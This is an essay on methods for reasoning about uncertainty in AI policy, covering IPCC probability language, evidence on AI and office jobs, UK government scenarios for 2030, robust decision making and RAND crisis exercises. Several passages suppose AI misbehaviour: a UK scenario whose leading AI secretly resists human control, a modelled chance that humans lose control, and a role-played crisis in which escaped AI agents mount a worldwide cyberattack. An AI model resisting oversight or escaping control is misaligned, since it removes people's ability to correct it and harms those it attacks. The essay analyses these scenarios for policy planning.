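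Budescu and different colleagues repeated the exercise in 24 countries and 17 languages for *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014). Some participants could consult a table of definitions, while others saw the numerical range next to the term in each sentence. People read the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC meant, taking "very likely" as less probable and "very unlikely" as more probable. Printing the range in the sentence brought their answers closer to the official meaning and helped them tell the terms apart. The pattern was similar in every sample, so it doesn't seem to be specific to English.

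The seriousness of an outcome also affects how readers interpret probability terms. In an experiment with undergraduate science students, Anthony Patt and Daniel Schrag found that fixed terms could lead readers to underestimate the probability of severe outcomes (*Using specific language to describe risk and probability*, 2003). People expect speakers to use stronger words for worse dangers, so they take those words to mean a lower probability.

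For a sentence such as "loss of control over AI systems is very unlikely this decade", the pull towards 50% would make readers overestimate the chance, while the discount for severity would make them underestimate it. An author can't know which effect will be larger for a given reader, so choosing a slightly stronger or weaker word won't fix the problem. Putting the number in the sentence is an easy remedy, and the 2014 study supports it directly.

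### What medium confidence in a probability means

Philosophers have the more basic complaint that nobody has clearly explained how the two scales fit together. Jebeile and Drouet (2014), in *Treatment of uncertainties in the IPCC*, attribute the difficulty to the panel's task of combining assessments of quite different kinds of uncertainty.

The IPCC's 2013 report, for example, judged it "very unlikely", with medium confidence, that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the planet by more than 6°C. "Very unlikely" means a probability of at most 10%, but anyone who is only moderately sure of that limit must think the probability could be higher. The finding doesn't show whether it could be 12% or 40%, and readers can't work this out by turning "medium" into a number, because under the guidance confidence "should not be interpreted probabilistically".

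The rules are also inconsistent on whether such a finding is allowed. One paragraph lets authors omit the confidence level next to a probability if confidence is high or very high, which implies that they may publish a probability with lower confidence as long as they state it. A page later, the criteria for assigning a likelihood to an event call for high or very high confidence. Katharine Mach, who helped write the guidance, and her colleagues found that the fifth assessment's author teams had handled the overlap between the scales in different ways, often without explaining how (*Unleashing expert judgment in assessment*, 2017).

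In *Climate Change Assessments: Confidence, Probability, and Decision* (2017), Richard Bradley, Casey Helgeson and Brian Hill propose a repair that ties confidence to the width of the probability range. The same evidence might support a range of 5–10% with medium confidence and 2–25% with high confidence, since a wider range is a safer claim. A reader then chooses the level of confidence to suit the stakes. A government could use the narrower range for a cheap measure that it can reverse next year, but before taking an irreversible one it should check that the decision still makes sense at 25%. This keeps confidence qualitative while giving it a definite role in decisions. The drawback is that report authors would have to produce several ranges for each finding, and they already struggle to agree on one.

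Enforcing the stricter rule would be simpler. Authors would widen each range until they had high confidence in it, and publish only that range. The 6°C finding might become "unlikely", meaning a probability of up to 33%. This would work for most findings, but it would lose information about rare disasters, where the difference between 10% and 33% can determine whether a government acts. AI reports contain many findings of this kind, so the first repair probably suits them better despite the extra work.

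### How the AI safety report describes uncertainty

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is the closest thing AI has to an IPCC assessment. Governments at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain commissioned the series. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, and 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU nominated members of an advisory panel. The experts had full discretion over the content, whereas governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line.

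On jobs, the experts describe their uncertainty in ordinary prose. According to Computer Weekly, they note that some people expect new jobs to offset the losses, while others argue that widespread adoption would significantly reduce employment and wages. The experts consider it too soon for a definitive assessment, but early evidence suggests that junior positions in fields like writing and translation are most at risk. They say forecasting is difficult because technical breakthroughs are unpredictable, economic conditions change and institutions respond in different ways.

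All of this is sensible, and the explanation of why forecasting is hard is more useful than a bare "low confidence" would be. But "some" and "others" could describe an even split or three dissenters out of a hundred, and "early evidence suggests" could refer to one survey or a dozen payroll studies. Ratings for evidence and agreement would clear up both points in about four words, without requiring a probability estimate. Ratings would help less with the pace of AI progress, where the report draws on the OECD's trajectories, because a scenario contains no finding to grade.

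The UN's 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI could also provide a common vocabulary. In the August 2025 resolution that created the panel, the General Assembly asked for a summary report every year but prescribed no scale for uncertainty, leaving that choice to the panel.

### Grading a claim about office jobs

Mastrandrea and colleagues advise grading causes and effects separately. In an AI report, the claim that AI has reduced white-collar hiring in the United States would then need two grades, one for whether there are fewer white-collar jobs than past trends would predict and one for whether AI is a reason.

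The main evidence for the first part is a November 2026 study by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by a former commerce secretary. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports the study. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The climate panel's guidance lets authors state overwhelming findings as plain fact, and a fall in headcount should qualify.

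The size of the shortfall is less certain. The researchers extended the 2005 to 2019 trend and got 33.4 million jobs, 1.5 million more than the actual 31.9 million. Slowing that trend by half a percentage point a year from the end of 2019 would remove about 1.1 million of the missing jobs. *Three Million Missing Jobs*, by the Institute's chief economist, Gad Levanon, extends the 2015 to 2019 trend for five office-based industries and finds twice as many missing jobs, a shortfall of about 8% compared with 4.5% in the November study. The two counts cover different sets of jobs, which explains some of the gap, but the choice of baseline clearly matters. Authors could therefore give the direction and a rough size, with perhaps medium confidence in the size.

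Levanon argues that a shortfall from temporary causes would shrink as conditions settle, and this one is growing. That is decent evidence that whatever is holding employment down has persisted, but it doesn't identify the cause as AI, because high interest rates could also have kept discouraging hiring. Employment in Levanon's industries peaked in November 2022, according to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026), and OpenAI released ChatGPT on the last day of that month. AI can hardly have started the decline, though it may have prolonged it. The November study's researchers name interest rates and the unwinding of pandemic-era hiring as possible contributors.

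Better evidence on the cause comes from comparing workers within the same companies. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used records from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to less exposed work, after the researchers controlled for shocks to each firm. Employment of experienced workers in the same occupations held steady. A rise in interest rates that hurts a whole company would not produce that pattern unless struggling companies cut junior programmers before junior nurses. The decline was concentrated in occupations where AI automates tasks rather than assisting with them, and it persisted when the researchers excluded technology firms.

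Other studies provide evidence against the claim. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) examined a government household survey for June to August 2026, when new graduates look for work. Unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 did not spike compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Including those who wanted a job but weren't searching made the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but it still showed no significant increase. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the claim is about hiring and the study measured unemployment, which counts a graduate who wanted to be an analyst but works in a café as employed.

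*We can finally say AI isn't killing jobs* (Kharazian, 2026) challenges the direction of AI's effect on employment. Kharazian, who works at Ramp, linked the company's data on business spending to workforce records for more than 21,000 American firms. Firms that adopted AI heavily increased their headcount by about 10% over the next two years and their entry-level headcount by 12%. But these firms were already growing faster than others, and some of their growth may have come at the expense of rivals who then hired fewer people, so the result is limited evidence about total national employment.

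The evidence on the cause could be rated medium, since plenty of it comes from several independent sources but none of it cleanly isolates the effect of AI. Agreement is harder to rate because the procedure calls for a team whose members write down their views separately, and a single reader of the literature can't replace that team. The studies cited by Fairlie and Wu offer a rough substitute. Four found sizeable declines and four found limited effects or other explanations, which suggests low agreement.

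Whether to add a confidence level depends on how seriously one takes Kharazian's result. If AI might be raising white-collar hiring overall, the direction of its effect is unknown and the rules allow no confidence level. The direction is clearer for the narrower claim that AI has reduced the employment of young people in exposed occupations, so "low confidence" seems defensible there. Mastrandrea and colleagues reserve "low confidence" for areas of major concern, which would surely include the first jobs of a generation of graduates.

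The likelihood step can't be completed because it calls for high confidence, which the evidence doesn't support. A panel could still produce a percentage through structured questioning, as modellers of cyberattacks have done, but that wouldn't justify assigning a likelihood. "About as likely as not" would also be wrong, because it would present ignorance as a probability of 33–66%. The finding might read: "White-collar employment in the United States has fallen since April 2023 while other employment has grown. AI has contributed to the fall (medium evidence, low agreement)."

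## The UK government's AI scenarios for 2030

A grade such as "medium evidence, low agreement" helps readers judge a claim about what AI has already done, but an official deciding how many nurses to train for 2030 also has to picture the conditions those nurses might work in. The OECD's trajectories cover what AI can do. The Government Office for Science, which advises British ministers and civil servants, has tried to cover the other conditions, including who controls AI, how widely people use it and what happens to jobs. It wrote one set of five scenarios in 2023 and another in 2026, using a technique called general morphological analysis.

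### Crossing out impossible futures

An analyst starts by listing the most important variables and the possible outcomes for each. A combination takes one outcome from every variable, so seven variables with six outcomes each give 279,936 combinations (Ritchey 2022, *General Morphological Analysis*). That is too many to read, so the analyst compares outcomes two at a time and rules out every combination containing a pair that can't occur together. This often removes 90% or even 99% of the combinations. The analyst then picks a few of the remaining ones that differ widely from each other.

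The pairs are manageable because their number grows much more slowly than the number of combinations as variables are added. With *n* variables of *k* outcomes each, there are *k*ⁿ combinations but only *k*² × *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Six variables with five outcomes each give 15,625 combinations but only 375 pairs, and a group could review that many pairs in a few days.

Some pairs of options contradict each other by definition. *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling* (Ritchey, 2015) gives an example from Swedish planning in the 1990s, which was to build bomb shelters only in the largest cities and also give everyone the same quality of shelter. Other pairs are logically possible but seem very unlikely given what is known about the world. Analysts may also exclude pairs they consider undesirable, provided they label them as such. Most exclusions are of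 these last two kinds, so a different group could be left with different combinations. Ritchey also warns against excluding a pair because of a link that runs through a third variable, since this can remove possible futures.

### From 32 combinations to five stories

More than 70 experts from industry, universities and government contributed to the first set, the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025). They worked quickly so the results could inform the AI Safety Summit in November 2023, but the report wasn't published until April 2025. The team began with 27 uncertainties and grouped them into five: capability, access to AI systems, safety, use, and international cooperation. Each had two extreme outcomes for 2030, making 32 possible combinations. Comparing the extremes in pairs reduced these to 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most diverse and interesting.

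The pairwise check saves no work here, because there are 40 pairs to compare and only 32 combinations. It is also blunt, because with two outcomes per variable, ruling out one pair removes eight combinations, a quarter of the total. The team called its two-ended scales "unrealistically binary" and restored the detail when it wrote the stories. The AI "Wild West" scenario, for example, scores 3 out of 5 on both capability and use, so it sits between several of the original combinations.

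The Government Office for Science published its second set of scenarios, *AI Scenarios 2030*, in June 2026. *AI Scenarios 2030* moves job displacement out of "use" and makes it a sixth uncertainty. This is an improvement because a single scale could not describe a country where nearly every firm uses AI and few people lose their jobs, which is roughly what one of the new scenarios describes. Each uncertainty now has a five-point scale, giving 15,625 possible combinations. The report does not describe a new process for narrowing these down, and four of its five scenarios have a close predecessor in the 2023 set, so the team seems mostly to have revised the old scenarios.

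| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Five stories cover the 15,625 combinations better than the proportion suggests, because a combination that differs from another by one point on one scale hardly needs its own story. Comparing Augmented Growth with Transformation Economy is also useful, because AI is equally capable in both and can do most of what a remote office worker does. In Augmented Growth, people stay involved in most tasks, unemployment holds steady and the economy booms. In Transformation Economy, two American companies dominate, British unemployment reaches recession levels and much of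 the profit goes abroad. Climate researchers get a similar contrast by placing different societies on the same concentration pathway.

Only one scenario has the highest capability level, and in it the leading AI system secretly resists human control. The 2023 set had two scenarios at that level, one with a safety score of 4, but the team merged them and lowered the score to 1. A treasury deciding how to tax and share the wealth from extremely capable AI therefore no longer has a scenario in which that AI stays under human control. The set also no longer includes a scenario in which AI is very capable but few people use it. The Government Office for Science acknowledges that laws, cost or organisational habits could lead to such a future, but every scenario with a capability score of 3 or more has an adoption score of at least 4.

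### No likelihoods and no British policy

The team excluded estimates of likelihood from both its scenarios and its advice on using them. The arguments about this choice are much the same as for emissions scenarios, but here the omission visibly affected the health department, one of the first departments to use the new scenarios.

Leaving out British policy is easier to defend, because a scenario that already included a national retraining scheme couldn't be used to test what adding one would achieve. The Government Office for Science conceded in the first report that the government is unlikely to do nothing until 2030. It also left out any largely favourable future, because most of the experts thought that reaching one would require government action. Readers of the 2023 scenarios could therefore conclude that AI will turn out badly whatever happens, and the team added Augmented Growth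 in 2026 partly to make the set more balanced.

That addition breaks the rule, however. In Augmented Growth, the "Five Eyes" countries, including Britain, have agreed on shared safety standards for the most capable systems. An official who wants to test whether Britain should push for such standards will find that it already has. Domestic policy is hard to separate from what other countries do when a treaty is involved.

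### Testing a policy against the set

To test a policy, officials take it through each scenario in turn and ask what would help or hinder it, who would gain or lose, and what they would have to change for it to keep working. They prioritise actions that are useful in more than one scenario. They can also start from a future they want and work backwards, or add a shock, such as one company pulling so far ahead that its rivals never catch up.

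Suppose the government plans to retrain laid-off office workers to install and audit AI systems. In Slow Burn, few people need the scheme. In Open Frontier, more do, but well-paid jobs of this kind are limited. The scheme works well in Augmented Growth, where firms create many such jobs. In Transformation Economy, only half of the displaced workers find new jobs, mostly ones that need manual skill or human contact, so the scheme trains people for the wrong jobs while tax revenue falls. Take-Off is similar, but the auditors also mostly approve recommendations they barely understand. Officials might respond by adding courses in care work and construction and deciding in advance what level of layoffs would trigger expanding the scheme.

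This is an easy way to notice that a scheme depends on one kind of labour market, but it can't show how strong the dependence is, because the result rests on invented details. One story assumes that "half find new employment", and the original scheme might do fine if the figure were 80%. Computational methods run a policy through thousands of futures to look for the point where it starts to fail. An afternoon's workshop with five stories can only show that such a point exists somewhere between them.

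The health department's exercise is the best-documented use of the scenarios. According to the case study in the 2026 report, the department assumed high AI capability and selected Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. It extended each scenario further into the future, then interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and people in the AI sector about whether the results were credible and what they would mean for patients and staff.

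The scenarios came without likelihoods, so the department made its own judgment about likelihood when it dropped the two low-capability ones. That judgment may be fair about capability, but Slow Burn is also the scenario in which public opposition keeps AI out of some healthcare uses and most organisations give it little autonomy. A health service that counts on AI to cut waiting lists should probably test its plans against Slow Burn first, because the expected savings don't appear in that scenario.

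The case study doesn't name any plan that the department changed afterwards. The Government Office for Science reports that departments across government have used the scenarios and that they are in regular demand, and 13 government bodies took part in workshops for the new set. This shows that the scenarios are popular, but showing an effect on decisions would take something like a before-and-after record of a spending plan, and the 2026 report contains none. Advice to ministers is often confidential, so some effects may not be public, and officials may also have learned things that never changed a particular document. Still, the 2023 scenarios had existed for more than two years, and one published example of a changed policy would have been stronger evidence than a general statement that departments use them.

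### How well the scenarios have aged

AI Disappoints, the lowest scenario in the 2023 set, became outdated fastest. In it, AI systems in 2030 still struggle with multi-step tasks, and only organisations that have overcome practical barriers use semi-autonomous agents. By February 2026, METR had measured a 12-hour time horizon on software tasks. The scenario also placed an "AI bust" in 2025, but outside funding for AI companies rose by more than 200% that year. The 2026 set places the market correction in 2028.

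Another of the 2023 scenarios was closer to what happened. In it, open-source developers who were short of chips learned to build powerful systems with less computing power. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a system it had trained at a fraction of its Western competitors' costs, and the Government Office for Science now estimates that freely downloadable models trail the best closed ones by about three months. The scenario was wrong about who would do this and why, but a department that had used it to prepare would still have asked sensible questions.

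Slow Burn and AI Disappoints both score 1 for capability, but they describe AI with very different abilities. In Slow Burn, AI writes nearly all code by 2030 and outperforms experts in software and cybersecurity. The scores are relative to what seemed plausible when each set of scenarios was written, so a policy that passed at level 1 in the first set has not been tested against level 1 in the second.

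The new minimum could become outdated just as quickly. At that level, AI systems in 2030 "support scientific discoveries but cannot autonomously drive breakthroughs", and remain limited at producing novel insights. The report lists mathematics among the fields where AI far outperforms experts only from the middle level upwards. But the report's own review of the evidence found early signs that AI was getting better at original insights, so Slow Burn assumes these will lead to little by 2030.

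A scenario for 2030 can't sensibly assume that AI will be less capable in any field than it already is, because a slowdown doesn't remove abilities that existing models have. Anyone using Slow Burn to plan research funding should therefore first compare its capability level with the best current models, and raise it wherever they are ahead. The rest of the scenario depends less on this comparison, because the low adoption it describes comes as much from law and public opinion as from the models' limits.

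### The Centre for Future Generations' five scenarios

The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, used the same technique. From an initial 25 variables it chose nine, each with a yes-or-no answer, giving 512 possible combinations. It asked 20 experts for feedback and excluded people with direct industry affiliations, whereas the British team consulted industry. It considered assigning likelihoods but decided against it.

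The Centre checked triplets as well as pairs, which catches contradictions that pairs miss. It reasoned, for example, that one developer can't be a year ahead of everyone while America's lead over China is under a year, unless there is an international agreement on AI development. It also discarded some combinations as irrelevant to policy, including futures with powerful downloadable models and no large-scale misuse, which it considered plausible but less useful for planning. That choice alone removes a quarter of the 512 combinations. A minister deciding whether to restrict such models would see only the futures in which they do serious damage, and could easily mistake the Centre's selection for evidence that they will.

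*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) sets out the resulting scenarios, which range from a plateau to a rapid take-off. They proceed year by year, which makes them easier to check. In The Plateau, coding agents are routine in software teams by mid-2026, which was about right, but by late 2026 progress has levelled off for lack of data and investment. METR's finding in November that some capabilities were still growing exponentially counts against that. In Slow Burn, progress slows only after 2028, so that prediction can't be checked yet.

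The Centre also set thresholds for its variables, such as AI making the whole AI research process at least three times faster, or a downloadable model trained with more than 10^27 operations. The Government Office for Science tells departments to decide what they would measure to tell which future is approaching, and these thresholds would be a reasonable starting point.

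## Robust decision making and AI policy

Robust decision making (RDM) is a way to find the conditions under which a policy would fail, such as how many layoffs would be too many for a retraining scheme to handle. Researchers at RAND developed it in the 1990s and have since used it on water supply, flood protection and energy.

Decision makers first write down the policies they are considering, the uncertainties they can't control, a model that calculates each policy's results under given assumptions, and the goals that define success. For the retraining scheme, the policies might be different numbers of training places. The uncertainties would include how many office workers lose their jobs each year and how many of them find work without help. The model could be a fairly simple spreadsheet. The goal might be that 70% of those laid off are working again within two years, for less than €3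 billion.

Analysts then test each policy in many futures, each with a different combination of values for the uncertainties. They don't need to say how likely each future is. They spread the futures widely over the plausible ranges, which includes combinations that nobody would have thought to write a scenario about. The resulting table lists each run's assumptions and whether the policy met its goals.

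Ten thousand rows are too many to make sense of by reading, so the analysts use scenario discovery. It turns the runs into what ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel call "interpretable input regions linked to policy-relevant outcomes" in *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery* (2026). One widely used algorithm, PRIM, starts with a box containing every run and repeatedly trims a thin slice off one side, choosing the slice whose removal most increases the share of failures among the remaining runs. The final box might contain the runs with more than 400,000 layoffs a year and fewer than 40% of those people finding work unaided.

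An analyst can judge such a description by its coverage, the share of all failures that fall inside the box, and its density, the share of runs inside the box that are failures. Suppose the scheme fails in 200 of 1,000 runs, and the box contains 150 runs, of which 120 are failures. Its coverage is then 60% and its density is 80%. Trimming the box further usually raises the density and lowers the coverage, so the analyst has to decide how many failures to leave outside the box in exchange for higher density.

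Unlike the British government's scenarios, these scenarios come from the weaknesses of a particular plan, so a different plan would produce different ones. The planners then revise the plan and test it again, since fixing one weakness can create another. They often make the plan adaptive by choosing what to do now, what to monitor, and what to do if the monitored quantity crosses a threshold.

### A water plan in Southern California

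In 2005 the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water wholesaler in a region that was changing from farmland to suburbs, drew up a 25-year plan. The agency intended to meet growing demand with 75% more groundwater and 600% more recycled water, and it had not considered climate change. Two years later RAND helped the agency test the plan against 200 combinations of assumptions about the climate, the price of imported water, water-saving technology and the agency's ability to meet its own targets. The agency counted the plan as failing if its total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above the original best estimate. Lempert and colleagues report that it failed in about 120 of the 200 cases.

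The plan failed when three of the six uncertain quantities changed together: rainfall dropped by at least 10%, the share of rain soaking into the aquifers dropped by at least 3%, and climate change affected imported water more than expected. If any one of these didn't happen, the plan did reasonably well, so a planner who changed one assumption at a time would have found little wrong with it.

RAND then tested an adaptive version. The agency would take the same actions at first, but every five years it would compare projected supply with projected demand and take further action if the gap exceeded a preset threshold. This cut the failures from 120 to about 30. The agency eventually chose the adaptive plan plus more recycling and more storage of water from wet years, which left 25, so nearly all of the gain came from the five-yearly reviews and the actions they triggered. Adopting every available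 improvement at once would have removed nearly all the failures, but would have been the hardest option to carry out.

The original plan failed in 120 of the 200 cases, but this 60% share is not its probability of failure, because it depends on the ranges the analysts sampled. A wider range for rainfall would have changed it. The comparison between plans is more reliable because the analysts tested every plan on the same 200 cases. The comparison also helped the agency win support for the plan, even from ratepayers who doubted climate change, since they could see the point of a check every five years without accepting a climate forecast.

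### Regret with three policies and three futures

Counting failures works when there is a clear goal. Without one, analysts often compare policies by regret. A policy's regret in a given future is the highest payoff any available policy would achieve there, minus the policy's own payoff. The minimax-regret rule picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest. *Regret-Minimizing Project Choice* (2023) traces the rule to work by Abraham Wald and Leonard Savage in 1950 and 1951.

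Suppose a government can wait, require safety tests before companies release advanced AI, or pause development. The AI may turn out to be harmless, dangerous in ways that tests detect, or dangerous in ways that tests miss. The invented payoffs below are in billions of euros, with the regret in brackets.

| Policy | Harmless | Detectable danger | Hidden danger | Average payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
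| Wait | 100 (0) | 10 (70) | 0 (60) | 37 | 70 |
| Require testing | 90 (10) | 80 (0) | 0 (60) | 57 | 60 |
| Pause | 50 (50) | 50 (30) | 60 (0) | 53 | 50 |

If the three futures are equally likely, testing is best because it has the highest average payoff. Minimax regret favours the pause because the government would forgo at most €50 billion by pausing, if AI were harmless, while testing could leave it €60 billion worse off than a pause if the danger were hidden.

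Suppose somebody now proposes a fourth policy, subsidising rapid adoption, with payoffs of 120, 0 and −20. It has the lowest average of the four (33) and the largest regret (80), so neither rule would select it. But it raises the best possible result in the harmless future from 100 to 120, which raises the regret of pausing there from 50 to 70. Testing still has a largest regret of 60, so adding a policy that the government would not adopt changes the choice under minimax regret from the pause to testing.

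Many decision theorists consider regret's dependence on the list of options a serious defect. A defender can answer that regret measures missed opportunities, which depend on what the opportunities were. The dependence is still awkward in politics, because whoever writes the list can influence the result. For example, an opponent of the pause would have good reason to get an extravagant subsidy onto the list.

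An analyst can also manipulate the result of using equal probabilities by changing the list of futures. Splitting hidden danger into two futures with the same payoffs, such as sabotage and theft, gives it half of the total weight. The pause then has a higher average than testing, 55 against 42.5. The split does not affect minimax regret.

RDM doesn't depend on either rule. RAND's analysts often look for policies whose regret stays low in most futures, and they also ask what somebody would have to believe to prefer one policy to another. If the harmless and detectable futures are equally likely, testing beats the pause by an average of 35 in those two and loses by 60 when the danger is hidden. The pause is therefore better if the probability of hidden danger is above 35/95, or about 37%. Ministers then only need to agree on whether the probability is above or below 37%.

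### Computational work on AI policy

Most writing that connects these methods with AI recommends them without applying them. Lempert (2025) argues in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* that experts should stop relying on predictions when everyone involved is sure to be surprised, though the abstract doesn't mention AI. *Model based policy analysis under deep uncertainty*, a post on the forum LessWrong based on a 2022 talk, introduces the tools to policy researchers. Other forum posts propose simulating governments, companies and users as separate agents, and searching tens of thousands of futures for weaknesses in AI regulations. They describe what such a simulator should contain but don't include results from one.

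*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) suggests that governments work out what they would need in a broad set of AI crises, then prioritize whatever is useful in many of them or protects cheaply against the worst. It recommends using robust decision making (RDM) to set these priorities, because governments otherwise tend to react to whichever risk is in the news.

The closest work to a computational study is a pair of papers by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its computing power between making AI more capable, making it safer and serving customers. At full speed, the shares are 50%, 5% and 45%, and the company takes 18 months to get from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything, with a 75% chance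 that humans irreversibly lose control along the way. The 18 months and the 75% are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

A regulator in this model must fix the shares before it knows how safety research works. Gan considers 13 possibilities. In some, safety research is less productive, in some it also makes AI more capable, and in some the danger continues after development ends. The regulator's regret is how much higher the chance of catastrophe is than it would have been if the regulator had known the truth when choosing. It picks the shares with the smallest maximum regret across the 13 possibilities.

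In the ten possibilities where safety research doesn't also advance capabilities, the regulator loses at most 0.28 percentage points through ignorance. In the other three, it can lose more, up to 5.9 points in one of the main cases. Finding out in advance whether safety research has this side effect would eliminate the 5.9-point loss, while finding out whether safety research is weak would not reduce it. This result is useful even to someone who distrusts the percentages, because it suggests which fact to investigate first.

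The same exercise shows that regret can be misleading on its own. If the danger continues after development ends, the chosen shares leave a 99.25% chance of catastrophe. Their regret is tiny only because a fully informed regulator with the same budget could hardly have done better. Gan warns that robustness here "does not mean low risk". Anyone who shows a minister a regret table should include the actual outcomes alongside it.

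The companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), comes closer to RDM's search for failures. A regulator promises to keep the monthly chance of catastrophe below roughly 1% and to delay no capability by more than 12 months. Without protection, the final AI system's monthly risk would be about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve the risk about 5.8 times. Even with all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months at the assumed productivity, for a total of 17.2 months. The company has 30 months, the original 18 plus the permitted delay of 12. If safety research is less than 17.2/30, or 0.57, times as productive as assumed, no policy can keep both promises.

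Gan also finds a policy that comes close to this limit. The company does only safety research for a period, then follows its original development path, which by then uses a smaller share of its much larger stock of computers. This policy requires at most 21% more productivity than the minimum for any policy. At that level, it lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of services.

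Neither paper is a full RDM study, and no such study of an AI policy seems to exist yet. The 13 possibilities all assume the same relationship between capability and danger, which is perhaps what experts disagree about most. The regret analysis also covers only fixed shares, so the regulator can't change course when it learns something.

### Triggers for AI policy

Some theory supports letting the regulator change course. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) studies a regulator that limits how far a company may develop a risky technology but doesn't know what the company will learn about it. The best policy is to relax the limit when further learning seems worth the risk and tighten it when the technology starts to look more dangerous.

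Someone has to choose what would move the limit. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), suggests that planners should revise any assumption of slow progress once AI can complete multi-week software projects by itself or automates more than half of AI research. Both are harder to measure than a gap between water supply and demand. In May 2026, METR's tasks were already unreliable above 16 hours, and the companies that know how much of their research is automated may not want to disclose it.

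The RAND report also warns against treating such indicators as "trip wires" that automatically trigger a response. AI has passed professional examinations and surpassed benchmarks that were supposed to last for years, and policy did not change dramatically after any of these milestones. Sarma and colleagues conclude that thresholds are hard to specify in advance and that the right response depends on circumstances.

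This is reasonable as a warning against over-detailed plans, but it gives up much of what made the water plan work. The drop from 120 failures to 30 depended on the assumption that the agency would act when the gap crossed the threshold. If crossing it only leads to a meeting, the model should include the possibility that the meeting decides nothing, and the number of failures would probably rise above 30. Governments' habit of ignoring AI milestones could just as well be a reason to commit to some responses beforehand, at least cheap and reversible ones such as an extra round of testing.

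### RAND's role-played AI crises

RAND also runs exercises called Day After AGI, which are easy to confuse with RDM because RAND is behind both. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Players sit around a table as senior American officials, hear about a crisis and have two hours to recommend a response to the president. Unlike RDM, the exercises don't use a computer to search through futures. According to Rich Girven, the team had run 52 sessions by autumn 2025, using nine scenarios and more than 1,400 hours of players' time, which works out at about 13 people per session.

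*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six of these sessions. Players first learned that China was starting a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. Then an American company announced that it had already reached AGI and asked the government for support. The players had to judge whether either claim was technically credible, and they wanted the government to have the expertise to do so quickly. Their advice depended heavily on what they already believed. Those most worried about falling behind China wanted to speed up American development or hinder China's, while those most worried about safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage for an understanding with China.

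*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four sessions of another scenario, in which AI agents that have escaped human control carry out a worldwide cyberattack. Players favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or the AI itself, so they thought it very important to identify the attacker quickly. They also wanted tougher infrastructure and a detailed plan written before the crisis.

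A role-played crisis can show what officials would ask for but not have, and where they would disagree. Across ten sessions, experienced players kept asking who was behind an attack or whether a company's claim was true, which is decent evidence that governments should work on answering such questions. The sessions are much weaker evidence about whether a response would succeed. Many players thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to a rogue AI that had spread as widely as the one in the scenario, but the scenario's writers had decided how widely it spread. The sessions also don't show how likely the crisis is, and Girven describes their aim as preparedness rather than prediction.

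The exercises could still supply material for an RDM study. Analysts could use the players' incompatible responses as the policies to compare, and the accuracy of attribution as an uncertainty to vary. They could then look for the attribution error rate at which retaliating quickly becomes worse than waiting for better evidence.

### Searching for failures with an unvalidated model

The main objection to using RDM on AI is that it requires a simulation model of AI and society, and nobody has validated one. Narrower models are not much better validated. Sarma and colleagues note that the influential models of when AGI will arrive usually come from single teams or individuals, and that other researchers haven't systematically tried to reproduce the results or find coding errors. GATE, a model that links AI development to economic growth, could serve as a simulator for some economic policies,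 but its assumptions about automation would need the same scrutiny.

RDM came out of a similar dispute. When a British task force set sail for the Falkland Islands in April 1982, RAND staff who distrusted the organisation's combat simulations challenged their colleagues to predict the war. The forces on both sides were known, and the voyage left plenty of time for analysis. The modellers declined, saying their simulations were for insight, not prediction. The sceptics wondered how useful a model's insights could be if nobody could trust its predictions.

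In robust decision making (RDM), a model can be useful for tracing what follows from a set of assumptions, even if nobody knows which assumptions are true. The water study found that three changes together would make the plan too expensive. An engineer can check that reasoning without believing any rainfall forecast, and the agency can decide whether the combination is plausible enough to prepare for.

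The method has also worked when human behaviour was unpredictable. After the attacks of September 2001, the American government guaranteed insurers against very large losses from terrorism, and in 2007 Congress debated whether to renew the guarantee, which it did. The Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office had estimated that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money, but they assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after an attack. RAND's analysts could not predict what a future Congress would do, so they varied compensation from 0% to 100%, along with 16 other uncertain factors. Lempert and colleagues report that assuming almost any compensation above zero would have reversed the agencies' conclusion.

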